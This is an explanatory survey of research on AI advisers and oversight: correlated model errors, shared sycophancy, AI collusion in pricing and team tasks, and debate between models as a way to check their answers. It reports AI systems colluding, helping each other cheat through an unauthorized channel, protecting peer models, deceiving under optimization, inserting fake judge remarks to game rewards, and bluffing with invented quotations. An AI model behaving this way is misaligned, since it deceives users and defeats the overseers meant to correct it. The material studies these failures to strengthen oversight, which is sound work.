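The theorem describes providers who have already reached an equilibrium, which may be hard to do. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied advisers who run independent tests at the same time. They proved that working out one adviser's best reply is NP-hard even with only two advisers, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Each possible result of the rival's test leaves the decision-maker with a different belief, and the adviser has to design a single test that works well for all of them. Closely approximating the best reply is also NP-hard, and finding an equilibrium is believed to be intractable in general.

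If the decision-maker has a single best action in every state, there is an equilibrium in which the advisers together reveal that action. This kind of equilibrium is easier to find, and it exists even if each adviser can send only a few different messages. For example, four advisers with ten possible messages each can reveal the best of 1,000 actions.

Hossain and colleagues then used neural networks to search for *local* equilibria, in which no adviser gains by changing his plan slightly. Many of these gave the advisers much higher payoffs than full revelation did. That is a concern for the 2*ε* theorem, because its proof has providers consider replacing their whole model with an aligned one, which a company that improves its model by small adjustments might never try.

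Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly stylized. It assumes that the user knows how every AI model behaves and draws the right conclusions from what each one tells her, which the decision-makers in the laboratory often failed to do.

It also assumes that providers can't change their models after she has decided how to use them. That suits models with fixed weights and little memory, but Collina and colleagues note that cheap talk may describe AI systems better as they come to remember and adapt. Providers may even prefer to avoid commitments. In one of Gradwohl and colleagues' examples, two lobbyists who compete by committing to their reports each get a payoff of 0.4, and the regulator learns the truth. Without commitment, they could each get 0.5 by telling her nothing useful.

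### Many users with different aims

One model often serves millions of people who want different things. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extended the theorem to many users, each of whom picks one provider. They found that the outcome depends heavily on whether a provider can give each user a different model.

Suppose two users each have to find the right one of 20 options. A user gains 1 by finding it, nothing by choosing wrongly, and 0.1 by playing safe. The first provider gains 1 when the first user finds the right option and 3 when the second user plays safe. The second provider gains 1 when the second user finds the right option and 3 when the first user plays safe.

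If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, there is an equilibrium in which both models reveal nothing. The users then choose the safe option, since guessing is worth only 0.05, and each provider gets 3. Anything a provider told its favoured user would also reach the other user, so the provider would gain at most 1 and lose 3. With personalized models, each provider can inform its favoured user without informing the other, and in every equilibrium both users learn the right option.

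In general, personalization protects every user if there is a group of providers whose payoffs each split into separate parts for separate users, and each user's aims are close to a weighted sum of the parts that concern her. Providers outside the group can enter the market without weakening this guarantee. But the guarantee covers only information that everyone in the group has. If one of them knows something the others don't, it may be able to withhold it.

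A shared model can also be safe under a stricter condition. Each provider's aims must be close to a weighted sum of the users' own aims, and its model must be able to reveal everything it knows. A user's loss is then at most 2*ε* divided by the largest weight that any of these providers gives her, so a user has little protection if they all give her little weight.

Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on the OpinionQA surveys, treating political groups as users. The average error was 30% to 40% larger for the stricter condition than for the other. With a single provider, dividing by the weight of the least protected group multiplied the error by about 7 for the best language model and by more than 10,000 for the worst. Adding one or two more models greatly reduced this multiplier, because different models gave weight to different groups. Weighted combinations consistently fitted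 some groups worse than others, and fitted people who called themselves very conservative worst of all.

With a shared model, a new user can also make existing users worse off. In one example, a provider has a single user and tells her everything, so she gets a payoff of 1. Then a second user joins, whom the provider would rather keep uninformed. The shared model that is best for the provider now reveals nothing, and the first user's payoff falls to ⅔, although neither her aims nor the provider's interest in her has changed. With personalized models, existing users keep their guarantee no matter who joins. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closer to the shared case, while accounts that store information about their users are closer to the personalized one.

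## Making AI advisers independent and opposed

The guarantee that Collina and colleagues proved relies on providers whose biases cancel out, but models from different companies may be too alike for that. Suppose a minister asks two separately trained models about a flood wall, and neither mentions that the riverbank under it is unstable. Both may have missed the problem, training may have given both the same habit of playing down bad news, or they may be colluding to get the wall built.

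These problems have different remedies, so she needs to know which one she has. She can start by asking each model directly about the riverbank. If a model still can't find the problem, it has a blind spot. If it finds the problem when asked but never volunteers it, whoever else is on the panel, a bias is more likely. If it volunteers the problem only when it is the sole adviser, she should suspect coordination, though it may just expect the other model to raise it. The test isn't conclusive, because a model that is hiding the problem can also hide it when asked directly.

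### Missing the same things

Suppose each of two advisers omits an important fact 20% of the time. If their omissions are independent, both omit it 4% of the time. If the omissions have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both omit it is

0.2² + *ρ* × 0.2 × 0.8

At a correlation of 0.6, both advisers omit a fact 13.6% of the time, more than three times as often as independent advisers would. When one adviser omits a fact, the other also omits it 68% of the time.

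Adding more advisers may not help much. Suppose each adviser misses 20% of facts, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 because they all find or all miss the same facts 60% of the time and err independently on the rest. A third adviser lowers the chance that everyone omits a fact from 13.6% to 12.3%, and no number of advisers can bring it below 12%. With three fully independent advisers, the chance would be 0.8%.

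*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar real models' mistakes are. The researchers used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. Good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On these questions, pairs from the first leaderboard chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even models that erred independently could match more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

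Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (91 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes.

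Faulty answer keys may explain some of this trend, because two excellent models that both give the right answer will seem to share a mistake if the key is wrong. But the trend is worrying for anyone who wants one model to check another. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of answers from a more accurate model from another developer.

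Several studies from 2026 convert these correlations into an equivalent number of independent advisers. If *n* advisers' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging their answers reduces error about as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. This number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, however many advisers there are. The figures below come from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) for numerical estimates, *SynthAVE* (2026) for product labels, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) for sentence comparisons, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) for forecasts. The last entry in the forecasting row comes from applying this formula to that study's correlation.

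| Task | Advisers | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making rough numerical estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Checking product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| Forecasting events | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The three forecasters were GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, each from a different company. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

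These numbers apply when a decision-maker averages the advisers' answers or counts their votes, but there are other ways to use a panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A decision-maker who can check a proof needs only one adviser to find the answer, not a majority.

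All these studies measured wrong answers, and nobody knows whether models' omissions are equally correlated. An omission may be easier for a second model to correct than a wrong answer, since the model only has to identify the fact, but omissions are also harder for the decision-maker to spot.

### Leaning the same way

Adding more providers doesn't help if they all share the same bias. Suppose every provider values each of the minister's options exactly as she does, except that it overrates the wall by 0.2. Any weighted average of the providers' aims then also overrates the wall by 0.2. The market alignment condition allows a constant correction, but it must be the same for every option. The best correction subtracts 0.1, which leaves the wall overrated by 0.1 and every other option underrated by 0.1. The smallest possible *ε* is therefore 0.1, and the theorem's guarantee weakens by 2*ε*,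 or 0.2.

She could lose out this way. If repairing the old bank is worth 0.6 to her and the wall 0.5, every provider values the wall at 0.7, so none gains by correcting her. If the wall were worse than the repair by more than 0.2, the providers would all want her to know the truth, so the danger is in closer decisions.

One adviser with the opposite bias can correct an error that the thousand can't. If a provider underrates the wall by 0.2, giving it the same weight as one of the others cancels the bias. If it underrates the wall by only 0.1, it needs twice the other provider's weight. This is the best argument for building opposition into a panel instead of hoping that a large market will supply it.

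Real models seem to share at least one bias, towards telling users what they want to hear. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which 11 models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more than people did. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Choosing the least biased model is hard because the ranking depends on the test. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), two tests ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other.

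Commercial competition may strengthen this bias. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users preferred and trusted the flattering models, which gives every company the same reason to build models that flatter. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Newspapers have a similar incentive to slant their coverage when their readers like slant.

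### Working together

Some AI safety researchers argue that no panel would work if the advisers were far more capable than their overseer. Twenty such systems could have different goals and still cooperate against her, as long as there was an outcome they all preferred to the one she wanted. There usually is one unless their aims are exact opposites. They might not need to communicate, if each could predict that the others would cooperate. The overseer couldn't join their agreement, because she couldn't predict them nearly as well as they could predict each other.

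The engineer Eric Drexler disagrees. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that collusion is fragile under conditions that a designer can choose:

- There are many advisers, and any one of them can spoil the plan.
- They have different histories and conflicting objectives.
- They can communicate only through a few limited channels.
- Each makes a single decision, with little chance to watch what the others do.
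- They don't share knowledge of their situation.

Drexler points out that designers have other reasons to want most of these conditions. For example, a designer who wants reliable answers will tend to use varied models to make proposals and other varied models to criticize them.

Advisers are more likely to expose a plan to deceive the minister if they decide independently. Suppose each of 20 advisers has a 10% chance of exposing the plan. The chance that at least one does so is 88% if they decide independently, but only 10% if they all reason alike and so make the same choice. Drexler's argument therefore depends on the diversity that the studies of shared errors call into question. It also requires a lone objector to have something the minister can check, because otherwise she may believe the other 19.

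Opposed aims would be a stronger safeguard. The sceptics accept that two systems with exactly opposite aims might have reason to expose each other, but doubt that current training methods can control a model's aims that precisely. A middle view is that careful design can make collusion very unlikely in a large group, but that two unconstrained systems become more likely to collude as they grow more capable.

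Experiments on pricing give some evidence about today's models. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had AI sellers set prices repeatedly without talking to each other. "Patient" sellers had instructions to maximize profit over a long period:

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
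| One with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Different goals and different data weakened collusion, but different model sizes did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Collusion increased when a third seller was added, then decreased with a fourth and fifth.

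Using several developers' models isn't a reliable remedy either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put inexpensive models from four companies into markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used Claude, they earned 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would make, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Mixing two companies' models sometimes raised the figure and sometimes lowered it. Only the mix with one model from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

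Collusion is easier for sellers setting prices than it would be for advisers who each give one private report, because sellers meet repeatedly and see each other's prices. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to teamwork, in which AI agents divided up jobs such as software tasks and hospital transfers. Giving two agents a private channel, with no instruction to misuse it, increased the pair's advantage over the rest of the group for 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence, because about half the models would show an increase by chance. When the pair were told to put their joint reward first, their advantage increased for 15 of the 19.

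Nakamura and colleagues also found that agents' talk often didn't match their actions. Some agents planned to collude and then didn't, while others gained an advantage without any suspicious conversation, so an overseer has to monitor both talk and actions.

There is also evidence of models helping each other outside such controlled team tasks. Greenblatt (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models from several developers sometimes misbehaved to protect another model. A designer therefore can't safely assume that models will stay apart or treat each other as opponents, though neither finding shows that rival advisers would conspire against a user.

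### Dividing a fixed reward

The most direct way to create opposition is to give two models opposite sides and divide a fixed reward between them, so that no deal can raise both their scores. But if the models share a goal beyond their scores, such as getting the wall built, they can still gain by cooperating.

A fixed reward also gives advisers a reason to invent disputes. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets nothing. An adviser that knows it is wrong gets nothing by conceding, but if it has a 10% chance of fooling the minister, arguing earns it 0.1 on average. It will therefore contest everything and exaggerate whatever helps its side.

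She could require an adviser that contests a point and loses to give its rival 0.12. The total would stay the same, and a hopeless argument would be worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.12, or slightly less than zero. But the penalty would also discourage a true objection that she was unlikely to believe.

To check whether the scheme works, she can include questions on which one side is plainly right and count how often the adviser on the other side concedes. If the models argue just as hard on these questions as on the rest, their disagreement is a poor guide to which questions are in doubt. She should also test whether the scheme improves her own decisions on questions with known answers, since a dispute can leave her more confused.

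### Rewarding what a rival left out

A designer can instead reward a model for adding what its rival missed. In one version of the training method in *Agon* (2026), a model reads a rival's working before solving the same problem. Apart from a small bonus for layout, it earns 2 points for a correct answer and 1 more if the rival's answer was wrong. *MADA-RL* (2026) scores a critic 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, subtracts the other models' average accuracy on that question, and doubles the result to get the training signal. A correct critic gets +1.5 if only a quarter of the others are right, and an incorrect one gets −1.5 if three quarters are right.

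Neither scheme rewards disagreement for its own sake, because a wrong answer never earns the bonus. A similar reward could go to an adviser that reveals a fact its rival omitted. This would push advisers to look for facts that others miss, but they would earn it least often when they are most alike. If each omits 20% of facts, a given adviser can reveal a fact its rival omitted for 16% of facts when their omissions are independent, but only 6.4% when the correlation is 0.6. Neither adviser gets a reward, and so neither gets any training, on facts that both omit.

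Both methods also need a known correct answer. On an open question, the minister has to decide whether an omission matters, and an adviser can pad its report with trivial facts. Rewarding advisers only for facts that would change her decision should reduce the padding. She can test this by planting important and trivial facts in the files and counting how many of each the advisers report.

### Using different developers or data

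Using models from different developers is easy, and it sometimes helps. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If omissions followed the same pattern, two advisers that each omit 20% of facts would omit 12.5% in common if they were from the same family and 9.4% if they were from different families. The panel of 21 judges also did better than any single judge, whereas in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* the best judge matched or beat the panel.

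But advisers from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another model family shared just as many errors with the original judge. Replacing that judge's verdicts with those from a second stage of checking helped most where the judge and the second stage differed most in their mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and use the same tests. It recommends measuring the correlation between errors directly, and again whenever a model changes.

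A second adviser that differs from the first may be worth having even if it is weaker. If one model omits 20% of facts, the other omits 30%, and the correlation between their omissions is 0.2, both omit a given fact 9.7% of the time. For two models that each omit 20% with a correlation of 0.6, the figure is 13.6%. But a weaker adviser may also make more false claims, which the decision-maker has to sort out.

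The correlation is hardest to measure for the best models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which includes leading models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, cautions that accurate judges make fewer errors to compare. A designer will therefore need many difficult questions from the field the advisers will work in.

Training models on different data won't necessarily give them different aims, either. If every developer rewards its model for pleasing users, the models may all learn to flatter, even from different examples. A designer worried about shared bias should present the same dispute to each model twice, once from each side, and see whether they all favour whoever is asking.

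### Separating the evidence and the advisers

Giving advisers separate files can make their omissions more independent, since they no longer all start from the same misleading summary. Separate files also make coordination harder, as unequal data did for the sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study. But an adviser can't expose what a rival is hiding if it has never seen the rival's file.

A reasonable compromise is for the minister to give each adviser some documents of its own and some that a rival also has. She can then check whether one adviser reports what the other leaves out of the shared documents. She can also compare their reports on the separate documents to see whether they still make the same kinds of omission. If they do, the cause is probably the models rather than the documents.

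Advisers who can't communicate can't agree on a story, but they may still tell the same one. The AI sellers kept prices high without exchanging a message, and two copies of a model can reach the same conclusion independently. Isolated advisers also can't reply to each other, so a false claim may go unanswered. The July 2026 incident shows why a designer should check that systems meant to be separate actually are.

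She can get some of the benefits of both isolation and reply by collecting the reports in two stages. Each model first reports alone. Each then reads the others' reports and is rewarded for correcting them, and every message goes through a record she can inspect. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing a private channel and verifying agents' claims both significantly reduced collusion. She can use planted facts to measure each stage separately. If the first reports include 80 of 100 planted facts and the replies add only two more, a second round of argument is probably not worth running, and she would do better to look for an adviser that makes different mistakes.

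## Testing opposed AI advisers before a judge

The best-studied way to set AI models against each other is a debate in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models on questions whose answers a person can't check alone. Two models each state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one model's win is the other's loss. The models train by debating copies of themselves, with the judge's verdicts as the reward.

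The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An example with prime numbers shows why that might be true. Suppose one debater, Alice, says how many primes there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million. The judge can't count them, so Alice must also give a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and her opponent Bob can point to it if he can count the primes himself. She then divides that half in two, and so on. After 20 divisions only one number is left, and the judge can expose the false count by checking whether that number is prime.

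Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture. An honest one argued for the correct digit and a dishonest one argued for a wrong digit. The judge, a third program, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. When the dishonest program didn't have to name its digit in advance, the honest one won only 74.4% of the time.

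Pixels are hard evidence, so the honest program brought out what its rival would have left hidden. When the lying program won, it had usually passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, probably because the programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The honest program couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have had a line. As with Lipman's partial proofs, a rival helps only if it can prove the kind of fact it needs.

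### Arguments that nobody can fault

Bob could beat Alice because he knew which half of her count was wrong. But a dishonest debater can break an easy question into claims so difficult that neither side can tell which one is false. Her opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge where the argument fails. The dishonest debater has left nothing out, yet the judge is no closer to the right answer. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, and it arose unplanned in early experiments.

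Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest model can win without vastly more computing power than it would realistically have. These debates avoid obfuscation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the shorter format and changed Bob's job:

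1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob states how likely each of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one that the judge can settle.

Bob wins if Alice can't find a figure that is clearly wrong. So if neither can locate the flaw, Alice loses, because she made the argument. Bob needs only about as much computing power as Alice.

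However, some correct arguments lose. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and fails if any of them is false. Bob can say each step is 99% likely to be true, which Alice will find hard to dispute. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then has only a 37% chance of being correct. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can find an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences in probability. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in how the main theorem defined this condition. When no such argument exists, the method rejects true claims, but it still doesn't accept false ones.

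### When the judge can't see the evidence

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the models had read and the judge had not. Each question had two possible answers, and a tool checked whether the models' quotations came from the story. The paper compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argued for one answer while the judge questioned it. The model was defending the wrong answer half the time.

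| Judge | No help | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In this setting a rival can expose an omission by quoting the missing passage, much as a competitor does in Milgrom and Roberts's model. There is some evidence that omissions contributed to human judges' mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues in which many of the mistakes happened because a lone consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

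But the comparison also favours debate because one of the two debaters always defends the right answer, while the lone consultant does so only half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore be right half the time, and the AI judges did little better than that.

Khan and colleagues also selected the most persuasive of several drafts of each argument. This made judges more accurate with two debaters and less accurate with one consultant. In a tournament that included models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the models argued more persuasively for right answers than for wrong ones, and the difference grew as the models became more persuasive. The accuracy figures in the table come from debates between copies of one model, so they don't show whether using models from different developers helps.

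Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions each. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were AI models no stronger than the debaters. Debate beat a consultant with an assigned answer on every task. When the debaters had an article that the judge hadn't seen, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but it didn't beat giving the judge the article. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. This suggests that much of the benefit in the earlier work came from showing the judge hidden text.

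### What a critic can add when nothing is hidden

A rival can still help a judge who has all the evidence, by finding something in it that she would have missed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model solve a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argue for its solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right, with or without comments from a critic. Nobody assigned the critic a side, so it could agree with the solution. The score below gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions:

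| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic | Correct verdicts the judge had checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | no clear change | 82%, 31% |
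| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | no clear change | 67%, 53% |

In the first three rows, the critic often supplied a missing fact that the judge could check, such as an input on which the program failed or a grid that didn't fit the proposed rule. These judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. On the programming problems, a second model arguing for its own solution didn't provide the same benefit.

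In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less for themselves after a critic had spoken, and tended to summarize its comments as if they were testimony. Before relying on a critic, a designer can measure whether it is more accurate than the judge and how much it reduces the judge's own checking.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference here, although they could bring out the exact figure in the cheap-talk models. The judges in the first three rows reached the same verdict with rebuttals as without them at least 94% of the time, and a solver's reply doesn't change whether a counterexample is valid.

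### People as judges

Two recent studies found that debates between AI advisers helped people, while consulting a single adviser did not. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about Covid-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after they consulted a single adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used statements about little-known technologies. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the technology, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements. Different models also acted as judges, without any planted beliefs:

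| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. With a single consultant, people's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their confidence rose. The gain from debate is encouraging, but people who heard a debate still did only a little better than chance, and finished just nine points ahead of those who heard a consultant.

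Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, which would explain why it did less for models that could already answer most of the questions. But they didn't record whether one debater mentioned facts that the other had left out. In an indirect test, people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. They should have done well if they had learned the underlying fact, but they were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

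Combining several people's votes after a debate, with more weight for confident voters, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how much the manner of arguing affects verdicts. Two models read a detective story and accused different suspects before judges who hadn't read it. In some debates, the researchers had one side use jargon, fallacies, longer speeches or early emphasis on a favourable point, though both sides still drew on the same story. Across 369 judges, these tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person.

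The researchers kept only altered debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an ordinary debater might have less effect. But training a model to win would select for the same kind of speech. The researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the study doesn't show whether an opponent who could answer the altered speeches would have cancelled the effect.

### Assigned sides and opposed aims

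Most of these experiments used two copies of one model and assigned their sides by prompt. Khan and colleagues matched different models against each other, but still assigned the answers by prompt. These experiments show whether hearing both sides helps a judge, but not whether two advisers who want different outcomes will expose each other. A model told to defend the wrong answer may lose nothing if the judge discovers the truth, and copies are likely to miss the same facts. If both advisers would rather keep something quiet, assigning them opposite sides of another question gives neither a reason to mention it.

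The original proposal didn't assign sides, so both debaters could give the same answer. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study came closer to this by letting a model choose its answer. When that model was the only adviser, judges believed it just as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against it, judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting its right ones.

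In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on opposed rewards. The model played both a solver of maths problems and a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included remarks written as if by another participant, such as the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it with the correct answers.

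The critic did bring out the solver's omissions, including skipped steps and unjustified claims. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The previous section described this weakness of a fixed reward.

When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic began to bluff, inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem. With this weaker judge, letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. So a rebuttal may be useful in training, where a critic can learn to lie, even though it added nothing when Elasky and colleagues tested untrained debaters. The critic also needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every time by writing at length.

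In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction. They call this a mild test, because a model that had learned a harmful aim might not drop it as easily. The two roles also share one underlying model, and their rewards conflict only over the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that debaters can reach a correct verdict and still choose which true facts to present.

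### Teammates who review each other's work

Models can also leave out something important because each treats it as someone else's job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

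The researchers compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, but there was little difference with two older or smaller models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

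Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, was more effective. On the sepsis task, this worked well for three of the five models, and adding a written safety specification from the manager worked for all five. On the news task, the same combination closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6.

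The transcripts suggest why reviews fell short. Teams were less likely than a lone agent to test the finished sepsis program on the artificial patient records supplied for the task, so they were less likely to discover that it missed cases. When they discovered this, they were less likely to fix the program, and some agents ignored the problem or left it to someone else. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the safety gap on this task but explained the gap on the news task less well.

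These agents were all Claude models working together toward a common goal, so the study doesn't show how rivals would behave. It does suggest that asking a second model for criticism may not be enough to uncover what the first left out. The safety lead ran on the same model as its teammates, but its task covered the whole program and it had the authority to act on what it found.
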